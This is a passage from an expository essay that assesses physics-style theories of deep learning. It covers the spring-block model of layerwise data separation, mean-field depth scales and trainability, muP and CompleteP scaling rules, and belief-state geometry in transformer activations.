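A linear network can resemble a frictionless chain on one measure of separation but not on another. He and Su point out that linear transformations leave their measure roughly unchanged, so a stack of linear layers would show almost no progress on it. A simpler measure divides the total variance within classes by the total variance between them. Suppose cats and dogs differ only along one direction, where the variance is 4 between classes and 1 within them, and the variance within classes along a second direction is also 1. If a linear layer doubles the scale of the first direction, the simpler ratio falls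 from 2/4 to 5/16, while He and Su's measure stays at 1/4.

The Basel researchers also demonstrate the theory with a folding ruler, but it is easy to confuse which end of the ruler corresponds to which end of the network. The University of Basel's project page, *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, describes how a slow, steady pull extends the outer sections, as in lazy training, where the outer layers carry most of the load. In a statement from the same university, *What a folding ruler can tell us about neural networks*, Morsch (2025) quotes Shi as saying that slow pulling corresponds to separation mainly in the shallow layers. This may be a slip, but no equation links the ruler to a network, so one could not tell from the ruler alone which end is the input. Shi and colleagues call the ruler demonstration anecdotal in their paper.

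### Does even separation help on new data?

The neutral analogy led to the more useful question of whether networks that divide the work evenly among their layers are better in some way, such as at classifying images they have not seen. The question arises because, for a given total extension, a chain stores the least elastic energy when every spring extends equally. In the example with five springs, the even arrangement stores 2.5 units of energy and the one with the outer springs stretched most stores 2.7.

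Shi and colleagues report that networks with more even separation tended to be more accurate on new images. When they added dropout to a network with uneven layers, the separation became more even and accuracy improved. Woodward expects an explanation to support this kind of what-if prediction, and an engineer could use it without knowing any mechanics.

But the experiment does not isolate the effect of evenness. Engineers have used dropout since the early 2010s because it reduces overfitting, so it could improve accuracy and even out the layers through separate effects. A stronger test would even out the separation in several ways, some without dropout, and compare networks that reach the same total separation on the training data. If evenness itself matters, each method should improve accuracy by a similar amount.

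The link between even separation and accuracy also predates the spring model. He and Su compared two networks with about the same accuracy on the training data. The one that followed the law classified 23.85 per cent of new examples correctly, compared with 19.67 per cent for one whose training had been partly frozen. Freezing changes much more than the evenness of separation, and both scores are low. He and Su add that some networks perform well on new data without following the law, although further training could restore it with about the same or better accuracy. In Morsch's account, Dokmanić treats the benefit of even separation as already known, but this evidence does not support so strong a claim.

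He and Su also give an algebraic reason to prefer even separation. Suppose two layers together reduce the fuzziness to a quarter, and a disturbance to the weights adds 0.05 to each layer's factor. If both factors are 0.5, their product becomes 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.303. If they are 0.9 and 0.278, it becomes about 0.311. For small disturbances of equal size in every layer, the product changes least when the factors are equal. He and Su concede that real disturbances are unlikely to be equal, and the argument concerns robustness to changes in the weights, not accuracy on new data. Still, the argument starts from the network's own quantities, while nothing in the chain of blocks corresponds to an unseen image.

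### Can an underived analogy explain?

The spring-block theory could be shown to be wrong, which makes it more informative than calling logits "energies". If noise had made the work less evenly spread across layers in most networks, the chain would have been a poor model of them. Shi and colleagues have also reduced a long list of training choices to two variables that seem to matter, and their diagram suggests what to change when the layers at one end of a network do too much of the work.

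The theory does not show why those variables matter. "Friction" describes how nonlinearity seems to hold back the shallow layers, but it does not identify what in the weights or gradients holds them back. The theory would therefore not satisfy Kaplan and Craver, who require a model's variables to correspond to parts of the mechanism. It also gives no formula for converting a dropout rate into an amount of shaking, or an activation function into two friction forces. A researcher can use it to predict that more dropout will shift work towards the shallow layers, but not that the layers of a new network will share the work evenly at a dropout rate of, say, 15 per cent.

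Other work shows what a derivation can add. *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) concerns a different diagram, of when a network learns at all, and compares calculated boundaries between the phases with simulations. Closer to the law of data separation, Gawade, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, derive equal steps from equations for a trained network. They use the simpler ratio of variances. For a network with L hidden layers of width N, they find

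final ratio / original ratio ≈ exp(−rL/N)

where r depends on the data and the architecture. In very wide networks, r depends on depth and width only through L/N, so 16 layers of 256 units should compress the classes about as much as 32 layers of 512. In their numerical solutions, networks of widths from 64 to 512 nearly coincided when plotted this way. Linear networks that they trained with noisy gradient descent followed the predicted factor per layer, after a slower start in the first few layers.

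The derivation requires narrow assumptions. The network must be linear, and the similarities between inputs must stay the same when two classes, or two examples within a class, are swapped. Gawade and colleagues say the law does not hold for general sampled data. They also credit Wang and colleagues (2025) with an earlier result of the same form that relied on assumptions about the inputs and the trained weights. These derivations support the frictionless case of the chain, but there is no comparable derivation for the effects of nonlinearity and noise, which are the theory's main subject.

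No independent group appears to have published a replication of the noise–nonlinearity diagram, though Shi and two others separately reproduced He and Su's experiments. The clearest published criticism comes from Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*. They accept that the spring-block theory can model data separation and gives some understanding of training settings, but object that it does not explain why the activations and weights of trained networks are *low-rank*, meaning that they use few independent directions. Rangamani and Unal consider this property crucial to explaining performance on new data.

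The objection has force, because a layer's rank can change while its separation stays the same. He and Su's measure ignores variation within classes that is perpendicular to the differences between class averages, so a layer could spread its activations over hundreds of extra directions without changing D. Rangamani and Unal also found that *weight decay*, a training setting that pulls weights towards zero, was necessary for the low-rank structure in their networks. Those networks predicted quantities such as a person's age instead of classes, so the result may not carry over to classifiers. But it suggests that a theory of feature learning may need variables other than noise and nonlinearity.

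The Basel group planned to apply its method to large language models next, according to Morsch. Researchers would first need to find a pattern in these models for the theory to explain, since He and Su did not find equal steps in BERT. They suggest this may be because language models learn features of individual tokens rather than whole sentences. If so, researchers would need a different measure of separation before they could test whether noise evens out the layers.

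## Signal depth and width scaling predicted by mean-field theory

The spring-block theory has no formula for making predictions about a new network from its training settings. Theorists have derived such formulas from networks' own equations using mean-field theory, which tracks only average effects. One formula gives the number of layers over which an untrained network keeps information about how similar two inputs are. In experiments, plain networks could be trained only up to a depth set by this number. Later theorists worked out how to change a network's learning rates and initial weights as it gets wider, so that engineers can tune a small model and reuse the settings on a large one. These are the strongest examples of physics methods producing new measurable quantities, although much of the derivation is ordinary probability theory.

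### Two inputs in a random network

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, studied networks before training. Each weight is a random number with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, where N is the number of units in a layer. Each unit also adds a random constant, its *bias*, with variance σ_b². In a very wide layer, a unit's total input is a sum of many independent random terms, so by the central limit theorem it follows a bell curve. A theorist can then ignore the individual weights and track only the variance q of that curve. If φ is the non-linear function, z is a standard normal random number and E is an average over z, the variance in layer l is

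q(l) = σ_w² E[φ(√q(l−1) z)²] + σ_b²

To follow two inputs, we also need the correlation c between the layer's responses to them, which is 1 if the responses are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Poole and colleagues derived a similar formula for how c changes from one layer to the next. With φ = tanh, a smooth function with outputs between −1 and 1, the variance usually settles within about four layers, while the correlation takes about 20.

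Identical inputs always stay identical, so c = 1 is a fixed point of the formula. If two inputs are nearly identical, each layer multiplies the small gap 1 − c by the slope of the formula at that point:

χ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* z)²]

where φ′ is the derivative of φ and q* is the settled variance. If χ is below 1, the gap shrinks and all inputs come to look alike, which Poole and colleagues call the *ordered* regime. If χ is above 1, similar inputs move apart until their correlation settles at a lower value, which is the *chaotic* regime. The boundary, χ = 1, is the *edge of chaos*. Biases favour order because every input receives the same ones, while large weights favour chaos. The predicted correlations closely matched simulations of networks with 1,000 units per layer.

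### The depth scale

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, calculated how quickly the correlation approaches its final value c*. Let ε(l) be the remaining distance from c* at layer l. Close to c*, the formula for the correlation is nearly a straight line with some slope s, so ε(l+1) ≈ s ε(l). After l layers the distance is therefore proportional to sˡ, which we can write as e^(−l/ξ) with

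ξ = −1 / ln s

This is the *depth scale*, the number of layers over which the distance shrinks to 1/e, or about 37 per cent. In the ordered regime s equals χ, and in the chaotic regime it is the slope at the lower fixed point.

The calculation is easy to check for a linear network with σ_w² = 0.9 and σ_b² = 0.1. The variance settles at 1, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1, and each layer then changes the correlation from c to 0.9c + 0.1. Two inputs with a correlation of 0.5 have correlations of 0.55, 0.595 and 0.636 in the next three layers. The gap between the correlation and 1 shrinks by 10 per cent per layer, so the slope is 0.9 and the depth scale is about 9.5 layers. A slope of 0.99 would give about 100 layers, and at the edge of chaos, where the slope is 1, the depth scale is infinite.

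The slope χ also affects the gradients used to adjust the weights. Training calculates these from the last layer back to the first, and each layer multiplies their average squared size by χ. Over 240 layers, χ = 0.9 shrinks it by a factor of about 10¹¹, and χ = 1.1 enlarges it by a factor of about 9 × 10⁹. Engineers had known since the early 1990s that gradients could vanish or explode. The theory added a formula for which initial weights cause which problem.

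Schoenholz and colleagues derived the result for gradients by assuming that the backward pass uses different random weights from the forward pass. This assumption is false, but gradients measured in a 240-layer network with 300 units per layer still agreed well with the prediction. The agreement was worse near the edge of chaos, mainly because the network was not infinitely wide. Theorists are still working on the correction for finite width, as in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026).

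### Which networks can train

Schoenholz and colleagues predicted that a network would train only if its depth was not much greater than ξ. They trained fully connected networks of 10 to 300 layers on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with σ_w² between 1 and 4. Training worked up to a depth of about 6ξ:

| Slope at the fixed point | Depth scale (layers) | Six depth scales (layers) |
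|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 57 |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 597 |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | 5,997 |

At a depth of 6ξ, the distance from the final correlation has shrunk by a factor of e⁶, or about 400. The number six came from the experiments and was not explained, but this single fitted number described the boundary for many weight variances, both datasets and two training algorithms. The shape of the boundary was a use-novel prediction, because ξ was derived without using the training results.

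Schoenholz and colleagues used dropout to separate the mean-field explanation from the older one based on vanishing and exploding gradients, which might seem to predict the same boundary. With dropout, two copies of the same input usually lose different units, so their correlation falls below 1 and the edge of chaos disappears. The depth scale ξ is then finite for every choice of weights, although some choices still keep the size of the gradients stable. If only gradient size mattered, networks with those weights could be trained at any depth. But dropping just 1 per cent of units limited training to about 100 layers, and ξ predicted the boundary at dropout rates of 1, 2 and 6 per cent.

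The link between ξ, the theory's depth scale for signals, and the depth at which training fails is much stronger evidence than a match between the theory and random networks would have been. Training could have failed at quite different depths, and ξ changes with the weights, unlike Mehta and Schwab's identity between renormalisation and Boltzmann machines, which holds for any weights.

*The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) objects that this literature never defines the "signal" that supposedly travels through a network, or explains why its survival should depend on the correlation between inputs. This criticism of the wording is fair, since a computer with enough precision could still distinguish two inputs with a correlation of 0.999. However, the correlation and the trainable depth are well defined, and the relationship the experiments found between them can be described without the word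 "signal". The theory still lacks a derivation of how small a difference between inputs gradient descent can use, which would also explain the number six.

### A network with 10,000 layers

In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) extended the theory to convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights across an image. They found the same boundary between order and chaos. The line at six depth scales again separated networks that trained from those that did not, this time at depths up to 600.

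Much deeper networks needed more than being at the edge of chaos. The slope χ describes how much a layer stretches a small change in its input on average, but a layer can stretch some directions and shrink others. If every layer multiplies the squared length by 1.5 in one direction and 0.5 in another, the average is 1, but after ten layers the squared length is about 58 times larger in the first direction and a thousandth of its original size in the second. Xiao and colleagues avoided this by starting with *orthogonal* weights, which preserve length in every direction. They compared two 4,000-layer networks whose initial weights had the same variance. The one with ordinary random weights was still below 60 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits after 90,000 training steps, while the orthogonal one reached 95 per cent after 10,000. The use of orthogonal weights came from random matrix theory,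 which goes beyond a mean-field average.

The theory also predicted a problem specific to images. If the initial weights are spread evenly over each grid, every layer averages neighbouring positions, and fine detail fades even at the edge of chaos. Very deep networks initialised this way could fit their training images perfectly but did worse on new images as depth increased. Xiao and colleagues therefore put all the initial weight at the centre of each grid. Distributions between the two extremes gave intermediate results, as expected if the loss of detail caused the worse performance.

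Xiao and colleagues used orthogonal, centred weights to train a 10,000-layer network to 99 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits and 82 per cent on CIFAR-10. The network had neither residual connections nor batch normalisation, which engineers normally relied on to train very deep networks. However, accuracy on new images stopped improving somewhere in the tens or hundreds of layers, so they suggested that the usual techniques probably improve the model itself as well as making it easier to train.

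*Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023) similarly concludes that, for fully connected networks, starting at the edge of chaos is necessary but not sufficient for the best trainability. It examines networks along the edge whose tanh units *saturate*, meaning their outputs are pushed towards −1 or 1.

### What residual connections and normalisation changed

The limit of six depth scales applies to plain networks and is now mainly of historical interest, because most modern networks have residual connections. Yang and Schoenholz (2017) showed in *Mean Field Residual Networks* that, with tanh units, these connections make the correlation approach its final value polynomially instead of exponentially. After 100 layers, a gap that shrinks as e^(−l/10) is about 0.00005 of its original size, while one that shrinks as 1/l is still 0.01. A residual network therefore stays near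 the edge of chaos for many layers without precise tuning.

Yang and Schoenholz could also predict which initial weights would give better results on new digits after training. The best predictor was how much the gradients grew in tanh networks, and how far apart two inputs moved in networks whose units replace negative numbers with zero. The best initial variances depended on depth, so two standard recipes that ignore depth could not be optimal. Yang and Schoenholz caution that their networks had no convolutions or batch normalisation and might not represent the residual networks used in practice.

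The theory made a more surprising prediction about batch normalisation, a technique engineers use to make training easier. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (Yang, Pennington and colleagues, 2019) showed mathematically that it makes gradients explode in deep networks without residual connections. Changing the variance of the initial weights cannot help, because the normalisation cancels the change, and no choice of non-linear function removes the problem entirely. The paper's experiments confirmed that such networks become untrainable at large depths. In shallower ones, a single training step evened out the gradients enough for learning to continue. These results apply to common ways of choosing the initial weights, and *Towards Training Without Depth Limits* (2023) later described batch normalisation without exploding gradients.

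### Why the best learning rate depends on width

Engineers choose a network's learning rate, initial weights and other settings before training, usually by trying many combinations, which takes too much computation for the largest models. They would like to tune a small model and copy its settings to a large one, but with the usual rules the best learning rate changes with width. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), by Greg Yang, Edward Hu and others, offers a solution called *maximal update parametrisation*, or μP.

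The change occurs because n independent random numbers with mean zero add up to roughly √n, whereas n numbers that tend to have the same sign add up to roughly n. Weights are independent before training, but training makes them correlated.

*Tensor Programs V* illustrates this with a network that has one input, n hidden units without a non-linear function, and one output:

f(x) = (Σᵢ vᵢuᵢ) x

Under the usual rules, in a network with n hidden units, each input weight uᵢ starts with variance 1 and each output weight vᵢ with variance 1/n. A step of gradient descent adds θuᵢ to each vᵢ and θvᵢ to each uᵢ, where θ depends on the training example and the loss. The new output contains the term θ Σᵢ uᵢ², which is close to θn because the squares are never negative and average about 1. If θ = 0.1 and x = 1, one step changes the output by about 100 with 1,000 hidden units and about 1,000 with 10,000.

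Dividing the learning rate by n would stop the output from exploding, but the input weights would then hardly change, which is a form of the "lazy" regime. In a wide language model, the vectors that represent words would barely change during training.

μP instead gives each set of weights its own rule. In this example, the output weights start with variance 1/n² and their learning rate is divided by n, while the input weights' learning rate is multiplied by n. Both sets now contribute about θ to the change in output, so one step changes it by about 0.2 at any width.

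The rules are slightly different for Adam, an algorithm commonly used to train language models, because it already adjusts the step size for each weight. If someone widens a model from 256 to 4,096 units, a factor of 16, they are:

| Weights | Variance of initial weights | Learning rate with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Input, including token vectors | unchanged | unchanged |
| Hidden | divided by 16 | divided by 16 |
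| Output | divided by 256 | divided by 16 |

The usual rules divide the hidden and output variances by 16 and leave every learning rate unchanged. In transformers, μP also divides attention scores by the key dimension instead of its square root, because training aligns queries with keys.

Under μP's rules, the curve relating learning rate to final loss should settle into a fixed shape as the network gets wider, so the best learning rate for a moderately wide model should be nearly the best for a much wider one. In a small image classifier, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192 under the usual rules but stayed the same under μP.

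### The GPT-3 experiment

The largest test in *Tensor Programs V* used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned a model 168 times smaller, with about 40 million parameters, and copied its settings to the large one. The search used 7 per cent as much compute as training the large model. On held-out text, the large model had a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model they retrained with the original GPT-3 settings. Across their set of tests, it performed about as well as the original 13-billion-parameter GPT-3.

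The paper reports two flaws in its comparison. The retrained baseline mistakenly used a different method of representing word positions, and the μP model used more precise arithmetic because training kept failing at the lower precision. These differences may explain part of the improvement. The μP model also did worse on some tests, such as predicting the last word of a passage after seeing several examples.

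Other experiments give clearer evidence that the rules matter. When the researchers copied settings from a small model to BERT-large under the usual rules, training failed. Under μP, training succeeded and reached a loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for an established baseline. Training under the usual rules also failed in machine translation when the small model was only a quarter as wide as the large one.

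The theory does not cover every hyperparameter. The right amount of dropout or weight decay depends on the quantity of data as well as the size of the model, so it doesn't transfer reliably from small models to large ones. *Tensor Programs V* also points out that transfer is useful only if the small model is wide enough for its best learning rate to match the large model's while its loss is still higher. Experiments show that the best learning rate does settle at a smaller width than the loss, but the theory does not explain why.

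### From width to depth

*Tensor Programs V* derived its rules for width but only tested whether settings carried over between depths. They often did, but the best initial weight variance did not. In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how to scale depth in a transformer. They multiply what each block adds to the residual stream by L^(−α), where L is the number of layers. Going from 2 layers to 128 would shrink this multiplier by a factor of 8 if α = 0.5 and by a factor of 64 if α = 1.

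Theorists had disagreed about the right value of α. Greg Yang and others had argued that settings could not truly transfer across depth for any α, and that 0.5 worked best in practice. Blake Bordelon and others had found that α = 1 allowed better learning in very deep networks. Dey and colleagues, who include Bordelon, compared the two values in models with 2 to 128 layers, and only α = 1 kept the best learning rate and initial variance stable as depth changed. They also derived that α = 1 is the only value for which every layer avoids the lazy regime as the network gets deeper, and they call the resulting rules *CompleteP*.

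At 1.9 billion parameters, CompleteP needed 11.8 per cent less computation than μP when each model had its best shape, and 34.4 per cent less when the model had 179 layers. Engineers often make models about 100 times as wide as they are deep, partly because deeper models did worse in earlier experiments, but those experiments used rules that put deep models at a disadvantage. With CompleteP, models only about ten times as wide as they are deep remained close to the best.

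Transferring the learning rate was less of an advantage when Dey and colleagues gave each model an amount of text suited to its size and also tuned the batch size and weight decay, because the exact learning rate then mattered much less. CompleteP still had the lowest loss.

### Physics or asymptotic analysis?

Deriving the depth scale doesn't require physics vocabulary. The derivation uses the central limit theorem, applies a formula repeatedly, and approximates that formula with a straight line near its fixed point. Yang and Schoenholz note that Amit Daniely and colleagues published similar work in the same year using the language of kernels, which are functions that measure the similarity of inputs. μP relies on the central limit theorem and the law of large numbers, and the one-hidden-layer example requires little more than counting how many terms align.

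Physics still contributed to the search by supplying the method, as it had for the threshold for Hopfield's memory. Physicists had used mean-field theory to study chaos in large random systems, and they knew that the distance over which parts of a system influence each other can become infinite at a phase transition. Theorists therefore had a reason to look for a critical line in a neural network's settings and a length that diverges there.

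μP has more in common with the scale models that engineers use. To reproduce the waves around a ship at one-sixteenth of its size, naval engineers tow the model at a quarter of the ship's speed, which keeps the ratio of speed to the square root of length the same. μP similarly fixes how much each layer changes per training step while the width varies. Simon and colleagues make this comparison in general terms, listing μP beside scaling analysis in physics and infinite width beside the *thermodynamic limit*, in which a physicist lets the number of particles grow without bound. Theorists who treat tokens as particles take similar limits.

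The mean-field equations only approximate real networks, because no real layer is infinitely wide. Experiments can therefore show where the equations fail, which makes them more informative than an exact relabelling. They also predict the effects of changes an engineer can make, such as raising the weight variance, adding dropout or doubling the width.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues argue that results of this kind are the beginnings of a scientific theory, which they call learning mechanics. They compare training to the motion of an object, with gradients as forces and the loss as potential energy. By itself, this comparison adds nothing to the equation for gradient descent. Their stronger argument is that the field increasingly produces quantitative predictions that experiments could contradict. They propose judging the theory by whether it is fundamental, mathematical, predictive,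 comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble.

The depth scale and μP do well on several of Simon and colleagues' criteria. Both are mathematical, and simple experiments can check their predictions. μP is also useful in Simon and colleagues' sense, since one of their goals is to greatly reduce the tuning of settings. The record is mixed on whether the two are "fundamental", which means that a theory should start from the basic description of training and eventually explain any assumptions it makes along the way. Theorists have yet to derive the limit of six depth scales or explain why the best learning rate settles before the loss does.

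The hardest requirement to meet is that a theory be "comprehensive". Simon and colleagues want one account of the training process, the network's internal representations and its final weights, and neither the depth scale nor μP comes close to providing it. However, Simon and colleagues do not expect a theory to describe everything, and they compare a complete description to a map as large as the world.

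### Objections

One objection is that the theory has had little effect on the largest language models. Much of it reproduces regularities that experimenters had already found, and μP is often the only practical success that critics grant. Simon and colleagues concede that theory plays little role in everyday deep learning and that engineers found most training methods by trial and error. They reply that scaling laws guide how developers divide computation between model size and data, that settings can be transferred from small models to large ones, and that theory has inspired new training algorithms. Scaling laws are mostly empirical, so they support a theory derived from first principles less strongly. The tests of μP and CompleteP described above also used models far smaller than the largest ones.

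Critics also doubt that even μP needed much theory, because engineers could have found its rules by experiment or from a very simple model. There is some evidence for this, since Dey and colleagues describe empirically developed methods of normalising layer outputs and learning rates that agree with μP across width. But a derivation can still help, as the dispute over depth shows. Experiments with the wrong scaling rule had suggested that shallow models were better, and the theory gave Dey and colleagues a reason to test a different rule.

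A deeper objection is that the theory takes too little account of data. Schoenholz and colleagues present the depth scale's independence from the dataset as a strength. It is one for predicting whether a network can train, but it also limits what the theory can explain. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that ordinary image networks can learn to reproduce random labels. The depth scale is the same whether the labels are random or correct, yet only a network trained on correct labels can classify new images. Any explanation of this difference has to refer to the data. Some critics conclude that researchers should work on a theory of data instead.

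Simon and colleagues accept that natural data have so far "defied simple characterization", and they list a theory of such data among the field's open problems. They still consider training worth studying, and Xiao and colleagues' experiments support that view. Their deep convolutional networks trained on the same images and fitted them equally well, but their performance on new images depended on how the initial weights were spread over each filter's grid. Data and the learning process both affect what a network learns, so a theory of only one would be incomplete.

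The word "theory" in the title of Simon and colleagues' paper may also lead readers to expect too much. They hope that learning mechanics will provide foundations for AI safety, but they aim to describe averages and expect interpretability researchers to study the mechanisms inside particular networks. Suppose a developer trains two language models of the same width and depth, one on medical records and the other on computer code. Mean-field theory gives both the same depth scale before training, and μP gives the same rules for widening them. Neither result identifies the concepts either model has learned or where its activations represent them.

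## Belief states and quantum formalism in the activations

Unlike mean-field theory, *computational mechanics* starts from the data a network learns from. Physicists developed it to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, and the domains and particles of cellular automata also come from it. Theorists use it to work out what an ideal predictor of a given text source would have to track, which they can draw as a geometric shape. Researchers have trained networks on such sources and found the predicted shapes in the activations. Some of the shapes come from the mathematics of quantum mechanics, although the networks run on ordinary computers.

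### Hidden states and beliefs

A *hidden Markov model* produces tokens by moving at random among hidden states. At each step, the probabilities of the next state and token depend only on the current state. An observer who sees only the tokens can't be sure of the current state but can assign a probability to each possible state. This list of probabilities is the observer's *belief state*.

One example, called Mess3, has three states and the tokens A, B and C. At each step it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.05 each. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.85, or either of the others with probability 0.075 each. An observer who starts with no information and sees an A should believe in the three states with probabilities 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. If the next token is B, the observer updates the belief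 as follows:

| Step | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Allow for a possible move | 0.773 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Multiply by the probability of emitting B | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
| Divide by the total, 0.163 | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

This is Bayes' rule. For a belief η, written as a row of probabilities, and a token x, the new belief is

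η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where T⁽ˣ⁾ lists the probabilities of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state, and multiplying by **1** adds up the entries.

Three probabilities that sum to 1 define a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token moves the point by its own rule. The rule for A squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller one nearer the first corner, and the rules for B and C do the same for the other corners. Applying the rules repeatedly produces smaller copies within copies, so the possible beliefs form a fractal.

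### A fractal in the residual stream

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer on Mess3 sequences. It had four layers, vectors of 64 numbers and a window of ten tokens, and its training data contained no information about the hidden states. For every possible context, they calculated the correct belief and recorded the final residual stream a. They then used linear regression to find the matrix W and constant c that brought Wa + c closest to the belief. Plotting the values of Wa + c reproduced the fractal in fine detail.

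The map had little freedom to create this match, because it has fewer than 200 adjustable numbers, while three tokens and a window of ten allow 88,572 contexts. When Shai and colleagues fitted the map to 20 per cent of the data, it worked about as well on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the contexts, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

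However, Mess3 is a less demanding test than the fractal suggests, because its next-token probabilities contain the same information as the belief. If the observer gives state 1 a probability b, the next token is A with probability of about 0.114 + 0.659b, so anyone who knows the next-token probabilities can work out the belief. A network that predicts Mess3 well has to compute those probabilities, so we should expect some trace of the fractal near its output. A straight-line relationship between activations and beliefs is less obvious, since the softmax needs the logarithms of the probabilities, and taking logarithms would bend the triangle.

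### Beyond the next token

The second process in the 2024 study separates beliefs from next-token probabilities. It repeats a cycle of three bits. The first two are random, and the third is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Suppose an observer knows that the latest bit was the first in a cycle. The next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first bit was. But if the first bit was 0, the third will match the second, and if it was 1, the third will be the opposite of the second. The observer therefore has the same forecast for the next token in both cases but different beliefs about how the next two bits are related.

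This process has 36 belief states. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between their representations in the trained network. The theoretical distances between beliefs accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in these measurements (R² = 0.95), while those between next-token probabilities accounted for only 31 per cent. The network therefore kept distinctions that made no difference to its next-token prediction.

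The geometry appeared only in the activations of all the layers taken together, not in any single layer. Shai and colleagues suggest that a network can discard these distinctions before its output, where it no longer needs them. But a map from all the layers has more free parameters than a map from one, and ten-bit windows allow at most 2,046 contexts, so this fit is easier to achieve than the one for Mess3.

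An ideal recurrent network must track beliefs to predict well, so finding them there would be no surprise. It reads one token at a time and carries information about the past only in its current activations. In 2001 Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield proved that such a predictor must retain everything about the past that bears on the future. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so the proof doesn't directly apply. The proof also doesn't require the beliefs to be linearly readable. Rick Goldstein set a transformer's weights by hand so that it predicts the three-bit process perfectly without representing its beliefs linearly. The experiments showed that ordinary training does lead to a linear representation.

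The theory describes what a transformer should compute, but not how. A Bayesian observer updates one token at a time, while an attention head adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens at once. In *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) examined the activations between the attention and feed-forward steps of a transformer trained on Mess3. They found a different fractal there from the one the theory predicts, and explained its shape by working out which belief updates attention can carry out. The final layer matched the original prediction. Considering the architecture as well as the data therefore explains more of the network than the belief geometry does alone.

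### Two numbers instead of infinitely many states

Some sources of text cannot come from any hidden Markov model with a finite number of states. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained networks on several of them. One, the Bloch Walk, has the tokens 0, 1, 2 and 3. To predict it perfectly, an observer needs only two numbers, x and z, which both start at zero. The probabilities of the next token are

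p(0) = 0.25 + 0.0687z, p(1) = 0.25 − 0.0687z

p(2) = 0.25 + 0.0687x, p(3) = 0.25 − 0.0687x

After a 0, the observer updates the two numbers to

z′ = (0.0687 + 0.25z) / p(0), x′ = −0.2404x / p(0)

The rules for the other tokens are the same except for swapped letters or signs. If the first token is 0, z rises to 0.27, which makes another 0 slightly more likely than a 1. If the second token is 2, x becomes 0.27 and z drops to −0.26, so a 1 is now more likely than a 0.

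A physicist would recognise x and z as the coordinates of a *qubit*, the basic unit of quantum memory, and the tokens as the results of measuring it repeatedly. But the updates use only addition, multiplication and division, and the network involves no quantum physics. The word "quantum" refers to a compact way of describing the source. Beliefs about a finite set of hidden states lie in a shape with finitely many corners, like the Mess3 triangle. The qubit's possible states here fill a disc, and each of the infinitely many points on its edge is a state of certainty. This gives some idea of why finitely many hidden states are not enough.

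Another source, the Moon process, has a three-dimensional description but no finite hidden Markov model or finite quantum model. Riechers and colleagues call it "post-quantum" because its description belongs to a family of hypothetical physical theories that includes quantum mechanics as a special case.

They trained transformers and three kinds of recurrent network on eight-token sequences and again looked for a linear map from the activations to the predicted beliefs. For comparison, they also tried to map the activations to the beliefs of a classical approximation that uses only the last three tokens. The table shows the R² for agreement in the angles between pairs of beliefs, for transformers and for LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network.

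| Process | Compact description | Three-token classical approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Mess3 (classical) | 0.99–1.00 | 0.50–0.88 |
| Bloch Walk (quantum) | 0.99–1.00 | 0.42–0.56 |
| Moon (post-quantum) | 0.99–1.00 | 0.36 |

Networks with random weights fitted poorly, so the geometry is learned. But the classical alternative is easy to beat. Riechers and colleagues note that many of its belief states are either identical or at right angles to each other, a pattern that smoothly varying activations could hardly match. The Bloch Walk also has the same weakness as Mess3, because x and z follow directly from the next-token probabilities; z, for example, is (p(0) − p(1))/0.1374. Another process, FRDN, gives stronger evidence. It has only two tokens, so one number fixes the next-token probabilities, but its beliefs vary in three dimensions. All four kinds of network represented those beliefs too.

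The claim that no finite classical model can generate these processes applies to exact models of sequences of any length. The networks read eight tokens at a time and store numbers with limited precision, so a table of the 87,380 possible Bloch Walk contexts would also work. The quantum description is more compact, but this advantage disappears for large quantum systems, because a network may need up to 4ᴺ numbers to imitate N qubits. Riechers and colleagues calculate that imitating a quantum computer able to break standard encryption would take more neurons than there are atoms in the observable universe.

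Physics is not essential to the description. Computer scientists use nearly equivalent models called *weighted automata*, and engineers applied Bayes' rule to hidden Markov models in speech recognition decades ago. The derivation works just as well with "two numbers and an update rule" in place of "qubit". The evidence therefore supports the claim that networks learn compact linear models of their data, but it does not favour a specifically quantum version of that claim. Physicists did supply the test cases, by proving which processes have compact descriptions of each kind, and they had a reason to look for a disc in the activations.

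### Ten dimensions or 242

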